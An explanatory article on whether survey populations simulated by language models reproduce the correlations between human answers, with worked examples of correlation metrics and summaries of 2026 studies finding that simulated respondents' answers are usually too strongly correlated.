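# Do survey populations simulated by language models reproduce the correlations between human answers?

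## What is a simulated survey population, and what do correlations between its answers show?

A simulated survey population, or silicon sample, is a set of questionnaire answers that a language model produces in the role of many different people. The researcher writes a description of each person (the persona), puts it before the questions, collects the model's replies and analyses them as if they came from a human sample. Academics use simulated populations to pilot questionnaires and to estimate the views of groups that are hard to recruit. Companies use them in place of consumer surveys. Some users only want percentages, such as how many people support a new bus line. Many want to know how opinions are related, for instance whether people who distrust strangers also favour longer prison sentences. For that, the simulated answers have to correlate with each other the way human answers do.

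The term comes from Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, who gave OpenAI's GPT-3 short first-person backstories drawn from the records of real participants in American surveys. They argued that GPT-3, with the right backstory, reproduces the answers of many different social groups, and they named this property algorithmic fidelity. Their definition requires ideas, attitudes and social background to be related in the model's output as they are in the human group. To test this, they took twelve survey answers from each person and had GPT-3 generate each one from that person's other eleven real answers. They then measured how strongly pairs of answers were associated, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. In the paper's 2022 preprint, the simulated associations differed from the human ones by an average of -0.026.

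That is very close, but the test was easy. Every association paired a generated answer with real ones, so GPT-3 never had to produce a full set of consistent answers by itself. The result also depends on the set-up. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, reran the study in 66 other defensible configurations, and the agreement between human and simulated associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement.

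Even so, use has grown quickly. Cummins counts more than 1,300 citations of the original paper and lists Ipsos, Qualtrics and Toluna among the sellers of synthetic respondents. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports a $2 billion valuation for one startup in the field. Doubt has grown too. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated Americans with real ones on nearly 300 questions, found an average gap of 12 points, and concluded that the method is not an adequate replacement for a survey.

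### From persona to table

For that comparison, Pew Research Center made one "digital twin" for each human panelist it wanted to simulate, according to its *Methodology* (2026). In the first of three surveys, it made 6,700 twins rather than the full 8,512 because of the cost of running the model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Each twin began as a profile listing the panelist's age, race, education, party, income, county, religious attendance, union membership and recent votes, among other things. Pew added 71 variables from a survey of political attitudes that the same person had completed in 2025, on topics such as whether most people can be trusted and whether to consider cutting future Social Security benefits. A second model, GPT-5.1, then wrote a short "expert reflection" on what a social scientist might infer from the profile.

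The software then put the profile and the first survey question into a prompt, with the answer options in the order the human panelist had seen. After the model chose an answer, the software added the question and answer to the prompt and asked the next question, repeating this until the questionnaire ended. The result was an ordinary survey table, with one row per simulated person and one column per question.

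Instead of simulating individual respondents, as Pew Research Center did, a researcher can ask a model directly what share of Republicans would agree with a statement. Pew acknowledges that such estimates are generally more accurate, but they can't be used to calculate correlations, which require two answers from each respondent.

Personas can contain much less detail than Pew's, or more. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from a single demographic attribute to the transcript of a two-hour interview. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) used the twin design on a larger scale, with 14,000 personas that each copied the attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae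 and Kaneko, 2026) instead generated 100 respondents from each combination of attributes, such as a woman in her thirties living in the United States. Respondents who share a persona differ mostly by chance, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and draws one of them at random. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to draw an improbable word.

The prompt also determines what can make the answers to two questions correlate. If the researcher asks every question in a fresh prompt, a simulated respondent's answers have only the persona in common. Kumagae and Kaneko point out that most earlier studies worked this way, and that among respondents with identical personas, this is equivalent to pairing the answers at random. If the prompt includes the respondent's earlier answers, as Pew's did, the model can also fit each new answer to them.

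### Items and correlations

An item is one question or statement in a questionnaire. Psychologists rarely rely on a single item, because its particular wording can affect answers in its own way. The Belief in a Just World scale, which Cummins used as a test case, has six statements expressing the belief that people get what they deserve. Respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and their score is the sum, between 6 and 36. Long questionnaires contain several such groups of items, and a group that measures one narrow trait or value is called a subscale.

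Here is an invented survey of five people who rated three statements from 1 to 6: "I like trying new things", "I enjoy surprises" and "I follow rules even when nobody is watching".

| Respondent | New things | Surprises | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

An item's marginal distribution is how often each answer appears in its column, regardless of the other columns. All three items in this table have the same marginal distribution, with one person at each answer from 2 to 6 and a mean of 4.

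The Pearson correlation, r, measures how far two columns rise and fall together. For each respondent, take the distance of each answer from its column's mean and multiply the two distances. Add up these products, then divide by a term that keeps the result between -1 and 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

For "new things" the distances from the mean are -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2. For "surprises" they are -1, -2, 0, 2 and 1. The products are 2, 2, 0, 2 and 2, which add up to 8. The squared distances in each column add up to 10, so the divisor is √(10 × 10) = 10, and r = 0.8. People in this little sample who like new things tend to enjoy surprises too. The same arithmetic gives -0.5 for new things and rules, and -0.4 for surprises and rules. A correlation matrix sets out all the pairs at once:

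| | New things | Surprises | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| New things | 1 | 0.8 | -0.5 |
| Surprises | 0.8 | 1 | -0.4 |
| Rules | -0.5 | -0.4 | 1 |

The diagonal is always 1 because every item correlates perfectly with itself, and the lower half mirrors the upper. Three items therefore have three separate correlations. In general, k items have k(k − 1)/2, which is 105 for a questionnaire of 15 items and 4,950 for one of 100.

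No correlation can be calculated if everybody gives the same answer to an item, because all distances from the mean are then zero, and so is the divisor. Cummins found this with some models, mostly at temperature zero and with no demographic details in the prompt, where the whole simulated sample gave identical ratings. Correlations are also noisy in small samples. With five respondents, an r of 0.8 could easily be due to chance, and even 85 are not many. In the human data that Cummins used, belief in a just world correlated at 0.26 with a measure of racial preference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins repeatedly split those 85 people in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. In samples of that size, a simulated correlation that differs from the human one by about 0.24 is as close as one from a second group of people would typically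 be.

### Same answers, opposite correlations

Suppose now that a second population gives exactly the same five answers about surprises, but different people give them.

| Respondent | New things (both populations) | Surprises (population A) | Surprises (population B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

On each question, the share of people choosing each answer is the same in populations A and B, so a pollster who reports one question at a time would find no difference between them. But the correlation between the two answers is 0.8 in A and -0.8 in B. People who seek out new things tend to enjoy surprises in A and dislike them in B.

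A simulated population can match every published percentage and still reverse the correlations between opinions. Kumagae and Kaneko deliberately built a generator with a milder form of this failure. It uses no language model and draws each answer at random from the human distribution for that question, ignoring the respondent's other answers. Its output matches the human survey on each question, but its respondents combine answers in odd ways. Across the whole questionnaire, they differ more from real people than real people differ from one another.

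With language models, too, matching human distributions seems to be a poor guide to matching human correlations. Cummins simulated the 85 people in 252 configurations and found that those closest to the human spread of scores were not also the closest to the human correlation between the two scales. The relationship between error in the spread and error in the correlation was -0.13 for one scale and 0.07 for the other. A clearly positive number would have meant that configurations that did better on one tended to do better on the other. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from a single pair of scales with a noisy human benchmark, but they fit the arithmetic. Kutzner and colleagues conclude that a match on single questions is not enough to support most serious uses of survey data, which concern relations between variables.

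### Nested structure

Questionnaires about traits or values usually group items into subscales, and subscales into broader dimensions. Items from the same subscale should correlate most, items from different subscales of the same dimension less, and items from different dimensions least, or even negatively, as the items about new things and rules did above. For example, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values groups narrow values such as stimulation and self-direction under the broad value of openness to change.

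A simple model explains where the order comes from. Classical test theory, which Suchecki and Florès summarise in the formula X = T + E, treats an observed answer X as a true score T plus error E. Split the true score into a broad part, which a person brings to every item of a dimension, and a narrow part, which matters only within one subscale. Now let the broad part account for 30% of the variance in each answer, the narrow part for 20%, and the error for the remaining 50%, and assume that all these parts are independent of one another. The correlation between two items then equals the share of variance they have in common. For a questionnaire of twelve items, with two dimensions, two subscales in each and three items per subscale, that gives:

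| Pair of items | Number of pairs | Parts in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subscale | 12 | Broad and narrow | 0.5 |
| Same dimension, different subscales | 18 | Broad only | 0.3 |
| Different dimensions | 36 | None | 0 |

Psychologists reason in the other direction, from correlations to traits. Nobody can observe a person's openness directly, but if answers to differently worded items about novelty are consistently correlated, a common disposition is a natural explanation. The drop from 0.5 to 0.3 is the evidence for the narrow trait, because if the two figures were equal, the subscales would be measuring the same thing. Similarly, the drop from 0.3 to 0 is the evidence that the dimensions are distinct.

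The ordering of the correlations is more informative here than their size, because size has simpler explanations. For example, some respondents agree with almost any statement. If the items are all worded in the same direction, this habit raises every correlation, whatever the items are about. It doesn't explain why novelty items would correlate with each other more strongly than the other items do.

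Correlated answers still do not prove that people have an underlying trait. Two items can also correlate because their wording is nearly identical or because of where they appear in the questionnaire. Kutzner and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which people rated their satisfaction with life as a whole and with one part of it. The two ratings correlated at about 0.32 when the general question came first and at about 0.67 when the specific one did. The order of the questions presumably did not change people's dispositions. Some psychologists also doubt that a hidden common cause is needed, since one habit can lead to another. A person who travels a lot, for example, encounters new food and new company, and may come to like both.

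A simulated population has no people whose dispositions could explain the answers. If its correlations have the same order of strength as human ones, the model has connected the items to the personas, and to the answers already in the prompt, in roughly human proportions. That may be all a researcher needs, but the connections must be neither too weak nor too strong. Kutzner and colleagues hold that a structure tidier than the human one should count as a failure. This standard rules out excess correlation, in which correlations are stronger on average among simulated respondents than among people.

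## How is a simulated correlation matrix compared with a human one?

For a single pair of questions, researchers subtract one correlation from the other. If the correlation is 0.65 among people and 0.40 in the simulated population (an example from Cummins), the absolute error is 0.25. A questionnaire of 15 items has 105 pairs, so researchers have to summarize 105 differences in a few numbers. The choice of numbers matters because a simulated population can have correlations of the right strength between the wrong items, or correlations that are far too strong but ranked in the right order.

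### Level and pattern

The usual first step is to copy the correlations above the diagonal of each matrix into a list, with the pairs in the same order. Call the simulated correlations x₁ to x_K and the human ones y₁ to y_K, where K is the number of pairs. Three formulas are common:

- Mean absolute difference: (1/K) Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ|
- Root mean square error (RMSE): √[(1/K) Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²]
- Pattern score: Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

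The mean absolute difference and the RMSE are both 0 when the matrices are identical. The RMSE gives more weight to large errors because it squares each difference. The pattern score is also a Pearson correlation, but each data point is a pair of items instead of a person. It measures agreement in the correlation pattern, meaning which pairs correlate more and which less. The correlation level, meaning the average strength of the correlations regardless of sign, needs a separate measure, usually the mean of |x| next to the mean of |y|.

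An invented questionnaire has four items, about new things, surprises, rules and tradition. In one simulated population, every correlation is double the human one. In another, the correlations are the same sizes as the human ones, but most belong to the wrong pairs of items.

| | Human | Doubled | Misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| New things and surprises | 0.4 | 0.8 | -0.1 |
| Rules and tradition | 0.3 | 0.6 | -0.2 |
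| New things and rules | -0.2 | -0.4 | 0.3 |
| New things and tradition | -0.1 | -0.2 | 0.4 |
| Surprises and rules | -0.1 | -0.2 | -0.1 |
| Surprises and tradition | -0.1 | -0.2 | -0.1 |
| **Level (mean absolute size)** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Mean absolute difference** | | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| **RMSE** | | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| **Pattern score** | | 1 | -0.60 |

The doubled population has a perfect pattern score, but its mean absolute difference is 0.20, the same as guessing that every correlation is zero. The misplaced population has the right level but a badly wrong pattern.

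Adding the same amount to every correlation also leaves the pattern score at 1. For example, if each simulated correlation were 0.3 higher than the human one, items that are unrelated among people would look clearly related in the simulation.

A simulation can roughly reproduce the order of human correlations while making them much too large. In *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, Robinson (2026) had the model Llama-3.3-70B answer 19 questions from the European Social Survey, generating ten respondents in each reply. The 171 simulated correlations had a mean absolute size of 0.596, against 0.193 among people, but their rank correlation with the human ones was 0.866. The mean absolute difference between the two sets was 0.415, about twice the 0.193 that a guess of zero for every pair would have given. When Robinson multiplied all the simulated correlations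 by the single number that fitted best, the error fell to about 0.10, so most of it came from their overall size. Choosing that number required the human answers, so the rescaling is a way to diagnose the error, not to correct it.

A simulated correlation matrix can come close to the human level of correlation but have a different structure. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated employees, tested what it calls decision models alongside generative language models. Most decision models came fairly close to the human level, with a median correlation of 0.28 against 0.22 for people. But their items mostly followed one general direction and did not group into subscales as the human items did.

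A lower error does not always mean a better simulation. If the simulated correlations are too strong, making every simulated person answer more randomly will pull the correlations towards zero and so towards the human values. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) point this out in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. To prevent this from favouring a method, they mainly compare methods with the same test-retest reliability, which is the correlation between two answers by the same respondents to the same item at different times.

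### Pooled, within-group and between-group correlations

All these formulas start from two correlation matrices that have already been calculated. Researchers can calculate the correlations by pooling all respondents, comparing people only with others in their own group, or correlating the group averages. These methods can give different results, even correlations with opposite signs.

Suppose four people in each of two countries rate, from 1 to 5, how much they worry about money and how much they trust their neighbours.

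| | Worry | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 3 |
| Country A | 2 | 1 |
| Country A | 2 | 2 |
| Country A | 3 | 2 |
| Country B | 3 | 5 |
| Country B | 4 | 3 |
| Country B | 4 | 4 |
| Country B | 5 | 4 |

Within each country, people who worry more trust their neighbours less, with a correlation of -0.5. But people in country B worry more and trust their neighbours more, on average, than people in country A, so the correlation is 0.5 across all eight people and 1 between the two country averages.

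The law of total covariance connects these results. Covariance is the average product of two answers' distances from their means, before the division that turns it into a correlation. Writing E for an average, the law is:

Cov(x, y) = E[Cov(x, y | group)] + Cov(E[x | group], E[y | group])

The covariance in the whole population is the average covariance within groups plus the covariance between group averages. In country A, the distances from the country's own means are -1, 0, 0 and 1 for worry and 1, -1, 0 and 0 for trust. Their products sum to -1, so the covariance across the four people is -0.25. Country B has the same value. Average worry and average trust are both 2 in country A and 4 in country B, and the overall mean for each question is 3. Each country is therefore one point from the overall mean in the same direction on both questions, which gives a between-group covariance of 1.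 The covariance in the whole population is -0.25 + 1 = 0.75. Each question has a variance of 1.5 across all eight people, so the pooled correlation is 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5.

The correlation between the country averages is perfect only because there are two countries. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation between two groups' averages can only be 1 or -1, unless the groups have the same average on one question. With ten groups it can take any value from -1 to 1, but it will often be large, because averaging removes most of the variation between individuals.

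Which correlation to use depends on the research question. A psychologist who wants to know whether worriers tend to be distrustful people needs the within-group correlation. Robinson obtains it by subtracting the group's mean from every answer before correlating:

r = Corr(x − E[x | group], y − E[y | group])

Researchers need the group averages to study why some countries are both more anxious and more trusting. For their American samples, Bang and colleagues use pooled correlations, which describe the public as a whole and include the part of every correlation that comes from differences between Democrats and Republicans.

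Differences between party averages can account for a substantial part of the correlation between answers. For a survey in which 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas, Bang and colleagues built a simple generator without a language model. It drew each answer independently at random from the answers of the whole public. The average correlation between areas was 0.16 times the human level rather than zero, because chance produces small correlations in any finite sample. When the generator drew from the answers of each person's own party instead, the figure rose to 0.45. It still drew each answer independently within a party, so the increase came entirely from differences between party averages.

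If a persona states a country, a language model can similarly shift each answer towards what it has learned about that country. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 study of the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from -0.03 to 0.52. A model might get many between-group correlations right this way without having learned much about which opinions go together among, say, Germans.

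### A test on the World Values Survey

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared correlation matrices built from group averages. The human data came from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and religious attitudes. The researchers selected 193 questions and ten subgroups: men, women, people over 30, old people, Germans, US Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives.

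Williams and colleagues simulated each subgroup in two ways, both based on Phi-3 Mini, a small language model. In the first, they gave the model a one-line persona, such as "a person born and raised in the United States of America". In the second, they used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model that other researchers had trained further on posts from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman and AskConservatives. They collected 500 answers for every subgroup and question, asking each question in a separate prompt.

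They then calculated each subgroup's average answer to every question and correlated each pair of questions across the ten subgroup averages. They left out 18 questions whose answers have no order and therefore no average. The remaining 175 questions form 15,225 pairs. The researchers also repeated the comparison after combining the questions into 12 topics.

| | Pattern score, questions | RMSE, questions | Pattern score, topics | RMSE, topics |
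|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 with personas | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | -0.018 | 0.718 |
| Shuffled human averages | -0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

The last two rows are reference points. For the shuffled averages, Williams and colleagues randomly reassigned each question's ten averages to the subgroups, which removes any relation between questions. Both methods did better than the shuffled averages on individual questions, but were very far from the agreement between two halves of the human sample.

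Which method was better on individual questions depends on the measure. Personas reproduced slightly more of the pattern of correlations, while OpinionGPT had the smaller error (RMSE). OpinionGPT had also come closer to the human answer distributions in eight of the ten subgroups. A researcher who looked only at distributions, or only at RMSE, would have chosen OpinionGPT, and one who cared about which opinions go together would have chosen the personas, but neither method was a good choice.

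The RMSE values look very large next to the correlations in Robinson's study because they come from correlations between averages. Randomly shuffled columns of ten numbers have correlations with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/9. Since the shuffled columns had an RMSE of 0.849, the typical size of the human correlations must have been about √(0.849² − 1/9) = 0.78, far above what is usual between individual people's answers. Guessing zero for every pair would also have given an RMSE of about 0.78, so 0.679 and 0.638 are modest improvements on that guess.

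These results are better evidence about the method of comparison than about language models in general. Phi-3 Mini is a small, old model, and reversing the order of the answer options shifted its average answer by about a fifth of the scale. Williams and colleagues reversed the options for half of the answers to balance this out. The confidence intervals are narrow (0.15 to 0.17 for the personas' pattern score), but they account only for randomness in the generated answers, not for the uncertainty from having just ten subgroups. The subgroups also overlap, since a German woman counts in two of them, so the law of total covariance does not apply exactly to them.

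Newer models do better on the same score. Kumagae and Kaneko found that Gemma-4-12B reached 0.69 on World Values Survey questions and Qwen3.5-9B 0.55. These results are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones, because Kumagae and Kaneko used only American respondents and 730 much narrower groups, each defined by up to eight attributes.

### Shuffling answers within a group

Kumagae and Kaneko also proved that this score does not depend on how answers are correlated within a group. Suppose we shuffle the answers to each question separately among the simulated respondents in one group. The respondents now have different combinations of answers, but the group's average on each question is the same. The correlation matrix depends only on those averages, and the score depends only on the matrix, so the score does not change.

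In the two invented countries, the correlations can change a lot while the country averages stay at 2 and 4 on both questions. Suppose a researcher reassigned the trust ratings in country A so that the four people, in order of worry, had 1, 2, 2 and 3 instead of 3, 1, 2 and 2, and did the same in country B with 3, 4, 4 and 5. The correlation within each country would rise from -0.5 to 1, and the pooled correlation from 0.5 to 1. If the researcher shuffled the real human answers in this way and compared the result with the original, the pattern score would be a perfect 1 and the RMSE would be 0.

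Kumagae and Kaneko confirmed the point with their random generator, which drew from each group's answer distributions. It scored 0.994 on the World Values Survey, nearly the same as the 0.995 between two halves of the human sample.

Kumagae and Kaneko do not consider this a defect, given the score's purpose. Group averages are the right data for finding out whether more religious groups also tend to be stricter about divorce, and the arrangement of answers inside each group is irrelevant to that question. Doing well on the score is also not easy for a language model, since the random generator did well only because it had the human distributions for every group. But the score can't replace a comparison of individual respondents, for which they propose a separate measure, the respondent coverage gap.

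Williams and colleagues acknowledge much of this limit. They asked each question separately, so they had only pooled answers from each subgroup, not complete sets of answers from simulated people. They suggest having each simulated respondent complete the whole questionnaire, with the earlier answers in the prompt, and correlating those answers directly. The same formulas for level and pattern would then apply to a matrix that depends on which respondent gave which answers.

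### Reference points

An RMSE of 0.2 or a pattern score of 0.7 is hard to interpret by itself, because how good it is depends on the number of items, the sample size and the strength of the human correlations.

The most natural standard is another human sample. Bang and colleagues compared two groups of people from the same survey and found a correlation error of 1.10 for a survey with 14 items, 0.72 for one with 12 and 0.26 for one with five. A simulation with an error of 0.6 would have more than twice the error between human groups on the five-item survey, but suspiciously less than that error on the other two. The average correlation between different issues in one human sample was 0.98 to 1.08 times that in the other, so a simulated average 5% above the human one would be unremarkable.

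Kutzner and colleagues recommend deciding how large a discrepancy is acceptable before looking at the results. They recommend setting limits in both directions, because they also count a structure that is too tidy as a failure.

When only one human sample is available, researchers can split it at random and compare the halves. This gives a split-half ceiling, the highest score a simulation could reasonably reach. The ceiling depends heavily on what they correlate. Williams and colleagues found a ceiling of 0.999 because each subgroup average combined many people's answers. Cummins studied a single correlation in 85 people, and it typically differed by 0.24 between the two halves. Halving the data makes both matrices noisier, so the ceiling can be somewhat too low for the full sample.

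Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave language models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees. They could then score those employees' real answers in the same way as the simulated ones, which provided a stricter standard for comparison.

Simulations can also be compared with generators that use no language model. Kumagae and Kaneko's random generator, for example, samples each answer independently from its marginal distribution. This method is a minimum standard for within-group correlations, because a language model that does no better has added nothing about how opinions are related. For between-group correlations, it can be very hard to beat if it draws from each group's own distribution; Kumagae and Kaneko's generator scored 0.994.

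A Gaussian copula is a harder standard. It reproduces each item's distribution and also the dependence between every pair of items. Kumagae and Kaneko built theirs in four steps:

1. They ranked the human answers to each question and converted the ranks into values on a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
2. They calculated the correlations between these values. Because some people had skipped questions, about half of the groups had fewer usable respondents than questions. The researchers therefore pulled the estimates towards a simpler matrix to reduce noise.
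3. They drew new respondents at random from a multivariate normal distribution with those correlations.
4. They converted each drawn value back into an answer, so that each answer appeared about as often as among people.

The copula does not use the meaning of the questions, but it does require human answers to the same questionnaire. A researcher who simulates respondents to avoid a survey may not have those answers, so the copula is a fair comparison mainly for researchers who have already collected some human data. For them it is a strong alternative, since the best language model tested by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė only matched it.

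The comparison also depends on whose answers the copula was fitted to. In their main analysis, Kumagae and Kaneko fitted theirs to groups that included the people they later evaluated it on, which gives it an advantage. They checked the effect by repeating the analysis with separate people for fitting and evaluation. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted theirs only to other respondents, which makes the comparison with language models fairer.

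### Ordered answers

Most questionnaire answers are ordered categories, such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". The Pearson correlation treats them as evenly spaced numbers, and its size depends partly on how many categories there are and how people are spread over them. Suppose two opinions are normally distributed and correlate at 0.5, but each question allows only yes or no, and half the people choose each. The Pearson correlation between the answers is 0.33.

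This can distort a comparison with simulated respondents. If they use only two of the six options on a scale where people use all six, the Pearson correlations may differ even though the underlying opinions are equally correlated. Polychoric correlations are meant to solve this problem. They are estimates of the correlation between the underlying opinions, based on the assumption that these are continuous and normally distributed and that the answer options divide them into categories. In the yes-or-no example, the estimate would be 0.5. Argyle and colleagues used the two-category version, the tetrachoric correlation, to compare GPT-3's predictions of people's votes with their actual votes.

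Polychoric correlations assume that answers reflect a hidden normal scale, which is debatable for people and harder to justify for a model that picks an option according to its probabilities. The estimates also become unstable when some combinations of answers are rare, which is likely if simulated respondents avoid the extreme options. A difference between the human and simulated matrices is more convincing if it appears with both Pearson and polychoric correlations.

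## Are correlations stronger among simulated respondents than among people?

Correlations are usually stronger among simulated respondents than among people. In studies from 2026, correlations in a typical simulated population were from 1.4 to more than five times as strong as those among people, depending on the model, the topic and how the researchers generated the answers. A few models came close to the human level, and some kinds of persona produced correlations weaker than those among people.

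### Political opinions

The excess is easiest to see between opinions on unrelated issues, which correlate only weakly among people. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged have opinions that fit a consistent ideology. Political scientists use the word constraint for the degree to which a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others. If Converse was right, a realistic simulated public should have little of it. Bang and colleagues tested this on three American surveys:

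- an experiment on newspaper op-eds, in which 622 online workers answered 14 items on climate policy, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes
- the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of the American public, in which 856 people answered 12 items on redistribution, crime and guns, sexual morality and abortion, civil liberties, and confidence in institutions
- the survey of 1,284 people on federal spending in five areas

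Each persona contained one respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and political ideology. Two of the models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, received each question in a separate prompt, and the researchers drew one answer at random according to the model's probabilities. They could not obtain these probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so it gave all of a persona's answers in a single reply. For each model, the researchers averaged the absolute correlations between items on different issues and divided this average by the same average among people.

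| Simulated correlation level divided by the human level | Op-ed survey | General Social Survey | Spending survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.73 | 2.36 | 1.58 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.80 | 3.23 | 2.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.65 | | |

The ratio between two groups of people was at most 1.08, so even the smallest figure in the table is well outside the usual variation between human samples.

A ratio of 4.65 is possible only because the human correlations are so low. If they averaged 0.1, the simulated ones would average 0.47. The human average cannot be more than 0.22, because the simulated average would then be above 1. Items on the same issue, such as two questions about climate policy, correlate strongly among people, so the simulated correlations cannot be as many times higher. On the first two surveys, the simulated correlations between such items were 1.2 to 2.4 times the human level.

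The difference seems to be only partly due to simulated respondents choosing some answer options too often, which can change correlations even if the underlying opinions are related correctly. When Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers to the op-ed survey to match the human percentages on each item, the ratio fell only from 1.73 to 1.54 for Qwen and from 2.80 to 2.43 for Gemma.

Another possible explanation is that people answer carelessly. Random errors weaken human correlations, so a simulation without them could have stronger correlations even if it reproduced people's real opinions exactly. This doesn't explain Qwen's results, because its simulated respondents were less consistent than people. After the same adjustment, their test-retest reliability was 62% of the human level, and their correlations were still too strong.

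Differences in consistency may explain why Gemma's correlations were stronger than Qwen's. In classical test theory, random error reduces the correlation between two equally reliable items in proportion to their reliability. Dividing the correlation ratio by the reliability ratio therefore removes most of the effect of random answering. Gemma's reliability on the op-ed survey was 109% of the human level, so the adjusted ratios are 1.54 / 0.62 = 2.5 for Qwen and 2.43 / 1.09 = 2.2 for Gemma. On the General Social Survey, they are 2.3 for Qwen and 1.7 for Gemma. These figures are rough, partly because some people really changed their minds between the two human interviews. But they suggest that Qwen's underlying opinions were correlated at least as strongly as Gemma's, and that its more random answers made the excess over human correlations look smaller.

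Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude items, using personas made of demographic traits. They estimated polychoric correlations and resampled the human respondents many times to account for uncertainty in the human estimates.

Instead of averaging the correlations, they measured constraint for the whole matrix in two ways. The first is the share of variance explained by the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the items that captures as much of their variance as possible. If all k items correlate with each other at the same positive value r, that share is:

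(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If 52 items are uncorrelated, the first principal component explains 1/52 of the variance, or about 2%. If every pair correlates at 0.1, it explains 12%, and at 0.3 it explains 31%. A large share means that one dimension, such as left versus right, accounts for much of the variation in answers.

The second measure, effective dependence, is based on the determinant of the correlation matrix. The determinant is 1 if no items are correlated, and it falls towards 0 as the items become easier to predict from each other. For two items it equals 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.2 gives 0.96 and one of 0.8 gives 0.36.

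The two measures can give different results. If four items all correlate at 0.27, the first component explains about 45% of the variance and the determinant is about 0.70. If the items instead form two pairs, with a correlation of 0.8 within each pair and 0 between them, the first component still explains 45%, but the determinant falls to 0.13. It falls because the determinant reflects any redundancy between items, not just the redundancy along one main dimension that the first component captures.

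Barrie and Cerina found substantially higher constraint (how strongly a person's answers are correlated with each other) among simulated respondents than among people. When they measured the simulated answers along the dimensions found in the human data, the leading dimension was too prominent and secondary dimensions were missing. Two simulated respondents with the same general leaning would therefore agree on far more of the other questions than two real people with the same leaning do.

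Something similar seems to happen with philosophers, whose views one might expect to be unusually consistent. Bang and colleagues report that the simulated philosophers in *The collapse of heterogeneity in silicon philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) gave answers to different questions that were too strongly correlated.

### Work, trust and happiness

American politics could be a special case, because party alone predicts so many opinions. The Lithuanian audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė is a useful check because it concerns people's attitudes to their jobs.

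The human data came from 263 employees who completed an anonymous online questionnaire in March and April 2020, during the country's first COVID-19 lockdown. It had 68 items in 12 subscales, covering work performance, work engagement, attitudes to organisational change, and engagement with that change. The researchers picked 100 of the employees, keeping the proportions of men and women and of managers and other staff, and gave 37 language models a profile of each one. A profile had eleven fields:

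- country, gender, age and education
- position, total years of work and years in the current organisation
- sector and size of the organisation
- the employee's ratings of how intense and how personally relevant recent changes at work had been

The models received an employee's profile and the questionnaire in Lithuanian, but none of the employee's answers. They returned all 68 answers in one reply. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė concluded that the simulated employees were too coherent and too similar to each other.

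Their follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*, measured the correlation level directly. It added eleven newer generative models and dropped one of the original 37 because too many of its questionnaires were incomplete. The average correlation between items was 0.36 in the median generative model, compared with 0.22 among all 263 employees and 0.25 among the 100 whose profiles the models had received. Those 100 are the fairer comparison, and 42 of the 47 generative models were above 0.25. The first principal component explained 49% of the variance in the median model and 33% among the same 100 people, so the median model also exceeds the human figure on one of the measures that Barrie and Cerina used.

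The ratio of 0.36 to 0.25, or 1.4, is lower than any of the ratios for American politics. It may slightly understate how much stronger the simulated correlations are, because it uses an average that keeps the signs of the correlations. The questionnaire includes items about counterproductive behaviour at work, which should correlate negatively with items about engagement. If a model exaggerates those negative correlations too, they lower its average.

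Not every model's correlations were too strong. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna had correlation levels of 0.23 and 0.24, almost exactly the human level. But their pattern scores, which measure how well a model reproduces which items go together, were only 0.60 and 0.57, compared with 0.92 for the real answers of the same 100 people. MiniMax M2.7 had the best pattern score of any generative model, at 0.81, and MiniMax M3 scored 0.76 despite its higher correlation level of 0.37. A researcher who chose a model by correlation level alone would have passed over these models with better pattern scores.

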